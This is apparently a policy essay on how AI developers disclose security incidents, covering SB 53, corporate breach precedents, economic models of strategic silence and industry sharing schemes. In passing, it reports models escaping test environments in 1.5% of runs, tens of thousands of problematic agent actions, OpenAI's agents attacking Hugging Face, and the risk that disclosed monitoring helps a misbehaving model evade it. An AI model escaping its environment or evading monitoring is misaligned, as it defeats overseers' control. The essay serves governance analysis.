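In November, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how to put SB 53 into practice. The study calls the law a critical first step but argues that California must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. It also argues that the state has to get the sorting of incident reports right early. Two of the study's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another has moved to the Office of Emergency Services.

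*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for reporting laws over technical standards. It is also a reason to define reportable incidents broadly. Lawmakers who want to learn from events before writing stricter rules need to hear about them, but California's lawmakers learned of the most important one so far from two companies' websites in July 2026.

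The legislature can take up new bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he welcomes parts of the plan, including incident reporting, according to Wiblin. But a law passed in 2027 would normally not take effect until January 2028. Lawmakers could make it take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote, or pass it by simple majority in a special session, after which it would take effect in about three months.

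Congress could override these state laws. In June, OpenAI published a plan to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) calls the strongest federal proposal yet.

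The bill would replace the three states' rules on incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the bill doesn't make this override depend on the new federal duties. If a court struck down the bill's transparency requirements, the ban on state rules could survive, leaving developers with fewer duties than they have now. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override California soon. A single federal deadline would be simpler for companies than three state ones, but unless Congress also drops the injury condition, a developer could still keep secret that its weights had been copied.

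## Precedents at Google, Uber and Microsoft

The law settles only some disclosure decisions. Older cases at other technology companies have shaped much of what people expect in the rest. In 2010 Google announced a theft that it could have kept private. Uber hid a breach from federal investigators in 2016, and in 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of a hack that it soon learned was wrong.

### Google's announcement of January 2010

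In mid-December 2009 Google detected an attack on its corporate systems, and it disclosed the attack publicly about four weeks later. According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), a blog post by its chief legal officer, the attack came from China and the attackers stole intellectual property.

Google disclosed the attack publicly, although the attackers had apparently got into only two Gmail accounts, where they saw subject lines but not the contents of emails. It could have decided that the public had no need to know, as OpenAI did after its 2023 theft. Google called sharing the information so widely an "unusual step". The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government report on a later hack, notes that Google's attackers hit more than two dozen companies, including Yahoo, Adobe and Morgan Stanley. Only Google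 both confirmed that it was a victim and publicly attributed the attack to China.

When Google published, it had found at least twenty other companies that had been targeted, in industries from finance to chemicals. It was notifying them and working with the US authorities. It did not disclose what the attackers had taken, how they had got in, or the names of the other companies.

Google was less clear about who was responsible. Villeneuve (2010), in *Google's New Approach*, noted the next day that the Chinese government's role was uncertain. But Google wrote that the attackers had mainly wanted the emails of Chinese human rights activists, and said in the same post that it would stop censoring its search results in China. Most readers would have concluded that Google blamed the government, although it had not said so. In March 2010, Google began sending users of its Chinese search engine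 to an uncensored site in Hong Kong.

The case supports a rule that a company should warn other targets even if it has lost only its own secrets. The private notices probably helped other targets more than the public post, which contained no technical details that another company could have used to search its own systems. A warning also helps only the companies that act on it. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Google's researchers later linked the group behind the 2009 attack to the one that hacked Microsoft in 2023. Between the two attacks, every other major cloud provider had worked to protect its login systems against such attackers, but Microsoft had not done enough.

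An AI developer may be in a different position from Google's. Google knew that other companies had been attacked, whereas OpenAI in 2023 knew of no other victim and could only have warned rivals that they might be attacked too. There are also so few leading AI developers that one could warn the rest by phone, without a public announcement. Google also had to explain why it might leave China, which gave it a second reason to go public.

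### Uber's payment to the hackers

In 2014 a hacker found an Uber access key in code posted publicly on GitHub and used it to download data on tens of thousands of drivers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating Uber's data security when hackers broke in again in October 2016. In the appeal court's ruling, *USA v. Sullivan*, McKeown (2025) describes the second breach as strikingly similar. The hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account, found more keys of the same type, and downloaded the unencrypted names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

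Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had testified to the FTC about encryption. Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the new breach. Instead, Sullivan and some colleagues tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the hack as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws, and did not mention that the hackers had downloaded data. Uber paid them $100,000, and they agreed to delete what they had taken.

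Sullivan then approved new statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted such data. When Dara Khosrowshahi took over as chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely claimed that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach, which Uber had kept secret for about a year.

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction of justice, for trying to impede the FTC's investigation, and of misprision of a felony, which means knowingly concealing a serious crime committed by someone else. The felony was the hackers' break-in. The trial judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

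In March 2025 an appeal court upheld both convictions. Sullivan had argued that the agreement retroactively authorised the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. McKeown replied that the hackers needed permission when they got in. Otherwise, she wrote, hackers could steal data, demand a ransom, and then insist that the company rewrite its bounty rules to make the theft legal. She added that an agreement meant to legalise the hack would have described it accurately.

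Sullivan also argued that withholding information is obstruction only for someone with a duty to disclose it, and that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The court left this question open. Nobody disputed that Uber had a duty to tell the FTC, and the judges were certain that the jury had found Sullivan guilty of causing Uber to break that duty.

He then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. MLex's *US DOJ opposes high court review of Uber security officer's conviction* (2026) reports that the Justice Department agreed with him that prosecutors must show a link between the obstruction and a government proceeding, but said his case did not raise that issue. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) shows that the court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026. The convictions therefore stand, although the refusal does not mean the Supreme Court agreed with the ruling.

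### The difference between silence and concealment

The Uber case does not mean that failing to report a hack is a crime in itself. McKeown summarises misprision as concealing a felony or failing to report it, but the statute joins the two with "and", and courts have long required some active step to conceal the crime.

| What Sullivan or Uber did | How to classify it |
|---|---|
| Did not announce the breach in 2016 | Silence, which data-breach laws may forbid |
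| Did not tell the FTC | Silence, in breach of a duty that Uber had |
| Had the hackers sign an agreement that omitted the stolen data | Concealment |
| Approved statements that Uber encrypted such data | Concealment from investigators |
| Told the new chief executive that the hackers had downloaded nothing | Concealment within the company |

By this standard, OpenAI's executives stayed silent in 2023 by not calling the FBI, but no public report suggests that they lied to an official or disguised the theft as something else.

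Silence is much harder to defend once a company has made a statement on the subject. Sullivan had testified about encryption, so the new breach made Uber's earlier assurances misleading even before he approved any new ones. An AI developer would face the same problem if it assured a regulator that its weights were secure and then learned that someone had copied them.

The rule from the Uber case is not to mislead investigators, whatever the company decides to tell the public. This rule is less useful to a developer that nobody is investigating. Uber was under federal investigation and had lost personal data, so it had duties that a developer might not have after losing only research secrets.

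The ruling also leaves companies free to pay people who report flaws. OpenAI thanked the researchers who reached its code repository in July 2026, and nothing in the Uber case makes that suspicious. McKeown did not decide whether a bounty programme can authorise such access in advance. But since permission granted afterwards doesn't make access authorised, a developer that wants outsiders to test its defences should publish the terms before they start.

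### Microsoft's stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read emails belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft uses such keys to sign tokens, the digital passes that show a user has logged in. Anyone with the key could forge tokens for consumer accounts, and a flaw in Microsoft's software made the forged tokens work on business and government accounts too. The hackers could therefore open almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

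The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, because it had paid extra for a detailed log of activity in its mailboxes and had written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The department contacted Microsoft on 16 June, and Microsoft disabled the key eight days later.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing old keys by hand in 2021, after doing so caused a major outage, and had not yet automated the process for consumer accounts. It lacked controls that other cloud providers had, as well as the logs to establish how or when the hackers got the key.

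The board also criticised how Microsoft warned victims, some of whom took the warnings for spam. Representative Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent. He changed it anyway, but learned only a month later, from the FBI, that hackers had been in his account. A company can meet a duty to notify without the recipients understanding what happened, and an AI developer that emails millions of users could easily make the same mistake.

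### Microsoft's uncorrected explanation

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the results of its major technical investigations. Microsoft had never found a crash dump (a snapshot of memory saved when a system crashes) containing the key, but it wrote that one of its systems had saved one in a 2021 crash and that the hackers had probably taken the file through an engineer's account.

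| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 September 2023 | Microsoft publishes the crash-dump explanation |
| Soon afterwards | It realises that the explanation is inaccurate |
| November 2023 | It tells the board so, but has not decided when to update the post |
| 5 March 2024 | After further questions from the board, it promises an update "in the near future" |
| 12 March 2024 | It adds a correction to the post |
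| 20 March 2024 | The board finishes its report |

Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, and its reasoning is persuasive. If a company doesn't know how an attacker got in, the same route may still be open. For six months, customers had reason to think Microsoft had found the cause, and they judged the safety of its cloud on that basis.

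Microsoft could have withdrawn its explanation before it had a new one, by adding to the post that it had not found the file and that crash dumps were one possibility among several. It could also have mentioned that its staff were working through 46 hypotheses about the theft. Perhaps it wanted to wait for a better explanation so that it would not have to correct itself twice.

A company should therefore tell customers as soon as it knows that a statement they rely on is wrong, even if it can't yet replace the statement. OpenAI did better in July 2026, when it corrected part of its first notice about Hugging Face within a week.

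Customers and outside researchers could check some of Microsoft's claims. The State Department had its own logs, and the security company Wiz independently found that the stolen key could open far more kinds of application than Microsoft had first reported. A hospital that uses an AI model through the developer's servers has no log that would show whether someone had copied or altered the weights. A developer's mistaken explanation could therefore go unnoticed for much longer, so the developer has a stronger duty to correct it than Microsoft had. Because sabotage of a model is hard to detect, a developer should also be slower to announce that an investigation has concluded.

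### The board loses its members

The board that pressed Microsoft to correct its post now has no members. President Biden established it by executive order, with members from government and the private sector, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)*. It was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

The board could not force anyone to give evidence, and its review of Microsoft took seven months. But it interviewed 20 organisations, kept asking Microsoft about the September post, and published conclusions that the company had disputed. The researchers from METR and Redwood were in a much weaker position at OpenAI in 2026, because the company could cut material from their report. The Hugging Face intrusion looks like the sort of case the board existed to review.

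TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* reports that a memo of 20 January 2025 ended all memberships of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). Its stated aim was "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. At the time, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign against at least nine US telecommunications companies. Katie Moussouris, a former member, says in Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) that any new members would probably have to start that review from scratch.

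Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that four Democratic senators asked the department in 2025 to re-establish the board, but that it was still empty in November 2026. That month Microsoft's email service failed for most of a day, and Microsoft wrote its own account of the cause. Officials have not linked the failure to hackers. Rosenzweig (2026) accepts in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that such "self-serving explanations" may be accurate but argues that an independent body should check them.

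Congress could create a replacement by statute so that a memo could not abolish it, but this might give its members only limited protection. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* describes how the same administration fired the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, and left it without enough members to issue a board report.

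## Why companies keep incidents quiet, and what disclosure does

While the Cyber Safety Review Board has no members, outsiders often learn of an incident only if the company decides to tell them. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the early 1980s. They were writing about salesmen and stock markets, but their reasoning applies to any organisation that knows more than its audience and wants the audience to think well of it.

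### Why silence ought to fail

Suppose everyone knows that a company has finished investigating a possible break-in. It can publish the finding or keep quiet, but it can't publish a false one. Findings are scored from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (harmless), and every score is equally likely.

If findings were spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), outsiders who assumed that a silent company had an average finding would guess 0.5. Any company with a better finding would then publish it. The companies still silent would all be below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Outsiders would lower their guess to match, and companies above 0.25 would publish too. This would continue until only a company with the worst finding had nothing to gain by publishing.

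Economists call this result unravelling. Grossman reached it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In Milgrom's version, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable. If companies behaved this way, there would be little need for disclosure laws.

### When outsiders can't tell whether there is a finding

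Unravelling requires outsiders to know that the company has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped that assumption to explain why managers are often reluctant to speak. In Dye's model the manager may have no information and, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) points out, can't prove that he has none. A silent company may therefore be hiding something or have nothing to report.

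Let q be the probability that a company has a finding, and suppose that it withholds every finding below a cutoff x. Silent companies are then of two kinds:

- A share 1 − q of all companies have no finding. Nobody knows their true condition, so on average it is 0.5.
- A share qx have a finding and withhold it. Their average is x/2.

Outsiders can't tell them apart, so they judge every silent company by the weighted average:

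(0.5(1 − q) + qx²/2) / (1 − q + qx)

A company exactly at the cutoff does equally well by speaking or staying silent, so this average must equal x. Multiplying out gives qx² + 2(1 − q)x − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is:

x = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

| Probability of a finding (q) | Cutoff (x) | Share of all companies hiding a finding | Share of silent companies hiding a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
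| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

When outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a company has a finding, the company can hide the worst 41% of findings. When they think the chance is 90%, it can hide only the worst 24%. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) explains that the more likely a company is to have information, the more likely it is that silence means concealment. OpenAI could keep its 2023 breach private for more than a year partly because outsiders had no particular reason to suspect one.

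In every row of the table, the hidden findings are the worst ones. If the model is roughly right, serious incidents are missing from the public record more often than minor ones.

The standard version may understate the problem. It scores a company with no finding at 0.5, but outsiders may assume that a company with no incident to report is perfectly safe. If they score it at 1, silence looks better and the cutoff rises to 0.73 for q = 0.5 and 0.37 for q = 0.9.

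### Audits and proof that nothing happened

An audit can make a developer's silence more suspicious even if the results are confidential, as long as outsiders know the audit took place. If a regulator announced that an auditor had examined a developer's records of access to its model weights, customers could ask the developer what the auditor found.

But the audit has to make it almost certain that the company has a finding. Raising q, the probability of a finding, from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changes the number of companies hiding something, because more of them now have something to hide. The number falls sharply only as q gets close to 1. A company can also keep q low by not looking for evidence, for example by not keeping logs that could reveal a theft.

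A way to prove that no incident had happened would also help. Companies without incidents would use it, and any company that stayed silent would appear to have had one, so unravelling would start again.

A developer can't prove a claim that broad, but an independent auditor might be able to confirm that every access to the weights between two dates matched an approved job. This wouldn't rule out a hidden recorder in a meeting room. A statement that the company "knows of no incidents" is much weaker, for the same reason that OpenAI's statement of "no indications" was weak after it found the recorder. Such a statement is still somewhat useful if the company makes it every quarter, because after an incident the company would have to lie, admit the incident or conspicuously skip the statement.

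### Costs, lawsuits and reputation

Dye's 1985 model covers information whose disclosure would change a company's share price but not its future earnings. Disclosing details of a break-in can change both, because rivals and attackers may use them. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) treats such commercially sensitive information as a separate reason for selective disclosure.

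Companies sometimes publish bad news they could have kept quiet. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that this can happen regularly when each company faces a cost or benefit from disclosure that outsiders can't observe. OpenAI's TanStack notice might be an example, since the company benefited from getting users to update their apps. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) describes a model by Beyer and Dye in which some managers always disclose what they know to build a reputation for candour. Investors then have less reason to suspect these managers of hiding something when they are silent.

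Lawsuits complicate the prediction that companies hide the worst findings. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) argues that higher damages can make a firm switch earlier from selective to full disclosure. It also describes a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which firms publish good news and very bad news but hide what lies in between. They publish the very bad news because hiding it would hurt their reputation too much. Which model fits better presumably depends on how likely outsiders are to find out what a firm hides.

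### Share prices after disclosed and hidden attacks

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne looked for evidence of withholding among listed US companies. They compared cyberattacks that companies had disclosed with attacks that companies had kept quiet and outsiders later discovered, using data from 2010 to 2015. Their summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), reports these average falls in share value:

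| | In three days | In a month |
|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed the attack immediately | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| Outsiders discovered an attack that the company had hidden | 1.5% | 3.56% |

The researchers also compared the attacks using the companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the type and number of records stolen, and the hidden attacks were more severe by both measures. Neither measure depends on the reaction of investors, who may have been punishing the secrecy as well as the attack. This supports Dye's prediction, at least for the hidden attacks that came to light. Nobody can measure the ones that never did, and those might be worse or much more trivial.

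The researchers estimate from the two sets of price changes that managers disclose an attack once investors already see a 40% chance that one has happened. This suggests that companies wait for suspicion to build up, but the figure depends on the model and isn't a precise threshold.

The researchers think fear of lawsuits is probably the real reason for silence, because lawsuits almost automatically follow disclosure. Yet technology companies, which they treat as especially likely to be sued, were more likely to disclose. Both can be true, since a company can be sued over the breach and again over hiding it. Managers may also have personal reasons for silence. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an attack before disclosing it when state law clearly required disclosure.

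The percentages don't apply to a privately held AI developer, which has no daily share price, but it probably has the same motive to hide attacks, because its staff and investors own shares whose value depends on what the next investor will pay. Companies that hid attacks also tended to have weaker governance and fewer stock analysts following them. A private developer has few or no such analysts, which suggests it would hide more, but unusually many journalists look for leaks at leading AI developers. The results apply more directly to Anthropic now that it is listed.

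The fall in a company's share price after a hack may matter less than the changes the company then makes to its policies. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that the market reacted only briefly to a company's first publicly disclosed hack, but that the company's policies changed for up to five years. The finding doesn't separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of the attack itself.

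### Breach notices and identity theft

Data-breach laws offer some of the best evidence on what compulsory disclosure does. US states adopted them at different times, so researchers can compare identity theft in states with and without a law. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) did this in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, using Federal Trade Commission data from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

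Romanosky and colleagues explain their method in an earlier version of the paper, which put the reduction at 5.7%. They divided the period into half-years, which gave them 800 observations, and controlled for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They expected the laws to work because people who received a notice could freeze their credit or close an account, and because companies would improve their security to avoid having to send notices.

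The effect is small and not very certain. The 2008 version of the paper found "no statistically significant effect", according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*. Later versions covered more years of data and more state laws, which is a good reason for the result to change. But the figures depend on victims reporting the crime, and in one survey 56% of victims didn't know how the thief had got their information.

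Romanosky and colleagues did not try to measure directly whether the laws reduced breaches, because companies started reporting many breaches only once the law required it. Counting reported breaches would have made the laws seem to cause them. Similarly, if California widens its reporting duty for AI developers and the number of reports rises, the increase won't show that developers have become less secure.

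The average also combines very different laws. A newer study by Kesari, described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, distinguishes laws by whether companies must tell regulators and credit agencies, who can enforce the law, and how much harm triggers a notice. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) suggests that companies may need oversight to make them comply.

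For AI developers, the first of the two mechanisms applies when someone steals chats, passwords or billing details. It doesn't help much with stolen weights, because customers can't disable a copied model. The second could apply to any incident that a developer would be embarrassed to report, and it has some support from other industries. Romanosky and colleagues cite research on American polluters that had to publish their emissions, which found that the companies whose share prices fell most then cut their emissions most. That pressure came partly from the stock market, so a privately held developer might feel less of it.

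### Does admitting a fault first preserve trust?

Public relations researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own bad news before someone else does. *Softening the blow* (2014) reports experiments in which this did considerably less damage to some companies than the same news from a third party, apparently because people found those companies more trustworthy. It made no difference for companies that already had a good reputation.

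*Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that disclosing first worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was trying to persuade them. OpenAI's first notice about Hugging Face would probably not meet that condition, because its praise for OpenAI's own models makes the persuasion easy to notice.

These results apply fairly well to private developers, because they concern consumers rather than shareholders. But reactions to a message in an experiment may not last, and a hospital deciding whether to keep using a model will want to know whether somebody has tampered with it. The experiments also compare incidents disclosed by the company with incidents disclosed by someone else, and do not test the outcome that tempts a company most, where nobody ever finds out.

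### AI incidents in company filings

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence on AI in *Whose Risks Count?* They collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems caused harm and 18,229 company filings with the SEC. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after the incident. They sorted both incidents and filings into 24 types of risk and checked whether the company had mentioned the type involved in the incident.

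| Type of risk in the company's filings | Share of the 1,901 incidents |
|---|---|
| Mentioned both before and after the incident | 44.5% |
| Mentioned only afterwards | 5.2% |
| Mentioned only beforehand | 0.4% |
| Never mentioned | 50.0% |

Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases, or 1.7%. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) used a different method, searching filings from the 12 months after each of 307 incidents for any mention of it. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the study found that companies disclosed the specific incident in 1.3% of cases.

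These low figures don't prove concealment. The incidents come from databases that rely heavily on news coverage, so most were already public, and a company the size of Alphabet need not tell investors about one bad chatbot answer. The researchers say they do not treat a missing risk as a finding that the company broke the law. The risks that companies did mention fit the idea that they disclose what could cost them money. Their filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, which include security vulnerabilities, but in only 2% of harms to society such as disinformation.

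Disclosure has also improved. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But many of the filings contained only general warnings, which a company can repeat each year whether or not anything has happened.

The study has other weaknesses. AI models did most of the sorting, though they agreed closely with a human on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. Matching by type of risk is also generous, because even a vague sentence can count as a match. Most importantly here, the incidents are mainly harms that AI systems did to other people, and the sample leaves out private developers, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The results are therefore little evidence of how often OpenAI, or Anthropic before its listing, kept quiet about attacks on itself.

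### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of misbehaviour by its models and a new process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Ten days later, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*).

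The larger number comes from unnamed sources, although Mother Jones' headline, *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026), attributes it to the companies. It includes both failed and successful attempts. Some of the incidents happened in tests where the companies were trying to make the models misbehave, and others happened in the real world. Most were not known to have caused any harm.

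A count like this depends heavily on how much testing a company does. Mills writes that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. One experiment gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tasks that it couldn't complete without escaping its test environment, and the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. A million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts, and a company that tested half as much would report half as many without being any safer.

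Most readers would learn very little if developers published every incident. Someone who spent five minutes on each of 30,000 reports would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A serious break-in could easily go unnoticed among thousands of harmless test results. Fred Cate, whom Romanosky and colleagues cite, similarly warned that people who receive too many breach notices may stop paying attention.

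Company filings provide some evidence that this can happen. According to research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, companies that warned investors about cybersecurity risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. The link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to give such warnings regardless of their actual risk.

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues want the SEC to define which AI incidents matter to investors, so that companies disclose only those. Their examples include major outages and systematic model failures. One advantage is that companies wouldn't choose which incidents to disclose. When OpenAI disclosed six incidents, readers couldn't tell whether these were the worst, the most typical or the easiest to explain. Dye's model gives them reason to suspect that a company would leave out the worst.

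Sam Altman has said that the Hugging Face attack was the most severe incident OpenAI had seen. If so, OpenAI's worst incident is public, but that isn't strong evidence of candour, because the company could hardly have kept it private.

Complete records can still help researchers who have the time and tools to search them. Researchers at METR and Redwood learned a great deal from the records of OpenAI's agents, and Allmendinger and colleagues needed thousands of incidents for their study. For everyone else, a rate is more useful than a large set of reports, if the company also describes the test and explains which cases it counted.

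## Norms and proposals for deciding whom to tell

A developer with no legal duty to report an incident may still have promised to tell someone. The leading AI companies have agreed to share information with one another and have published safety policies. Researchers have proposed stronger promises and ways for outsiders to check that companies keep them.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

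The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in AI models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* defines threats as those "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models". This definition covers a hacker who tries to steal a model's weights, and probably an employee who corrupts them.

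Sharing under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is voluntary, and at first only members could take part. The Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, lists the members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI or Hugging Face. The agreement therefore gave OpenAI a channel for warning Anthropic about an intruder, but not for warning the company attacked by OpenAI's own agents.

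Competitors need rules for sharing information with each other because doing so can break competition law, and a warning about an attack may reveal how the victim's systems work. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as getting better at detecting intruders.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). It mentioned no case in which a member told the others about a break-in or a dishonest employee. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) calls the details of the agreement's use "unclear". A forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, says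 that the full agreement isn't public, so the commenter couldn't see how anyone would enforce it.

The clearest public example of companies using the channel concerns distillation, which means training an imitation of a model on its answers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the forum to detect customers who do this. OpenAI confirmed its participation. All three were losing money to the same outsiders, and none had to admit a mistake to the others. A company that has lost secrets through its own carelessness has much less reason to tell a rival.

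### Government and cross-industry schemes

Banks and electricity companies exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, which collect reports from a whole sector and pass on what others need to know. Gekker and colleagues want one for AI, and the White House called for one in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Existing government channels include the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Gekker and colleagues argue that such general channels were not built to collect AI incidents, remove the sensitive details and send the rest to competing developers. Companies therefore often don't learn of a failure that another has discovered until it happens to them.

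They want such a centre to put speed ahead of completeness, because a warning about an AI system can be out of date within months. They also warn that some members would take information without contributing any, that lawyers would worry about liability, and that a database of every developer's weaknesses would itself be worth stealing.

In August 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack, an alliance of more than 120 organisations led by the chipmaker Nvidia proposed another scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the draft principles include confidential reports of incidents and near misses, and "timely notification to any affected organizations". No single company would control the findings. The notification principle would have applied to Hugging Face, but the published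 list gives no deadline, which leaves "timely" open to interpretation.

### What the companies promise in their safety policies

Anthropic organises its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) around a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, outside review and internal governance. None of the headings is about telling anyone of a theft or an insider, though a broader section could contain such a promise. In an earlier version, Anthropic promised "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios" and a way for staff to report noncompliance anonymously to a company officer, neither of which involved telling an outsider.

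In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called version 3.0 of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time. He approved of its requirement for protection against insiders, but a company can provide that protection without promising to report the insiders it catches.

Anthropic's risk reports might still reveal an incident. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company claims that the "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment", roughly the risk that somebody has trained a model to misbehave on purpose, "is low". If Anthropic later caught an employee doing this, it would have to revise the claim in its next report or leave readers with one it knew was doubtful.

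The other companies' policies are no clearer about whom they would tell:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, requires safeguards that are robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external". When the Future of Life Institute asked about incident response, OpenAI replied that it "has developed and continues to improve" its programmes, without naming anyone it would notify.
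- Google DeepMind, in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (2025), aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses an unmitigated risk to the public. The theft of research secrets would not trigger this.
- xAI, in its Risk Management Framework (2025), lists notifying law enforcement among the steps it might take on learning of an imminent and significantly harmful event.
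- Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) is mainly about which models are too dangerous to develop or release, and contains no comparable promise to report a theft or tampering.

These promises mostly concern preventing an incident or responding to an emergency. None would clearly have required OpenAI to tell the FBI about the theft from its staff forum. To be useful after a theft, a promise would have to specify whom to tell and by when. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI now asks governments to impose security requirements on developers, but it could adopt a notification rule for itself without waiting for a law.

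### Reports on models used inside the company

Developers often use a new model themselves before they announce it. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview available internally for six weeks before announcing the model in April 2026. Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. For insider threats, the report would cover means (how much the model could help someone who wanted to cause harm), motive (staff vetting and past security violations) and opportunity (how many people have access and how the company monitors them).

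*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists more specific questions, including what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A regulator who knew that experts reviewed 10% of changes would have asked about sabotage before it happened.

Companies have some fair objections. Rivals could learn how a developer trains its models, and might speed up their own work if they saw that the developer had shifted computing power to internal research. A description of the monitoring could also help an insider or a misbehaving model avoid it. Charnock and colleagues answer that the public can have summaries while auditors and regulators see the details, and that a company can publish some facts after a short delay. They admit that these measures won't remove the risk of embarrassment.

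### Outside audits

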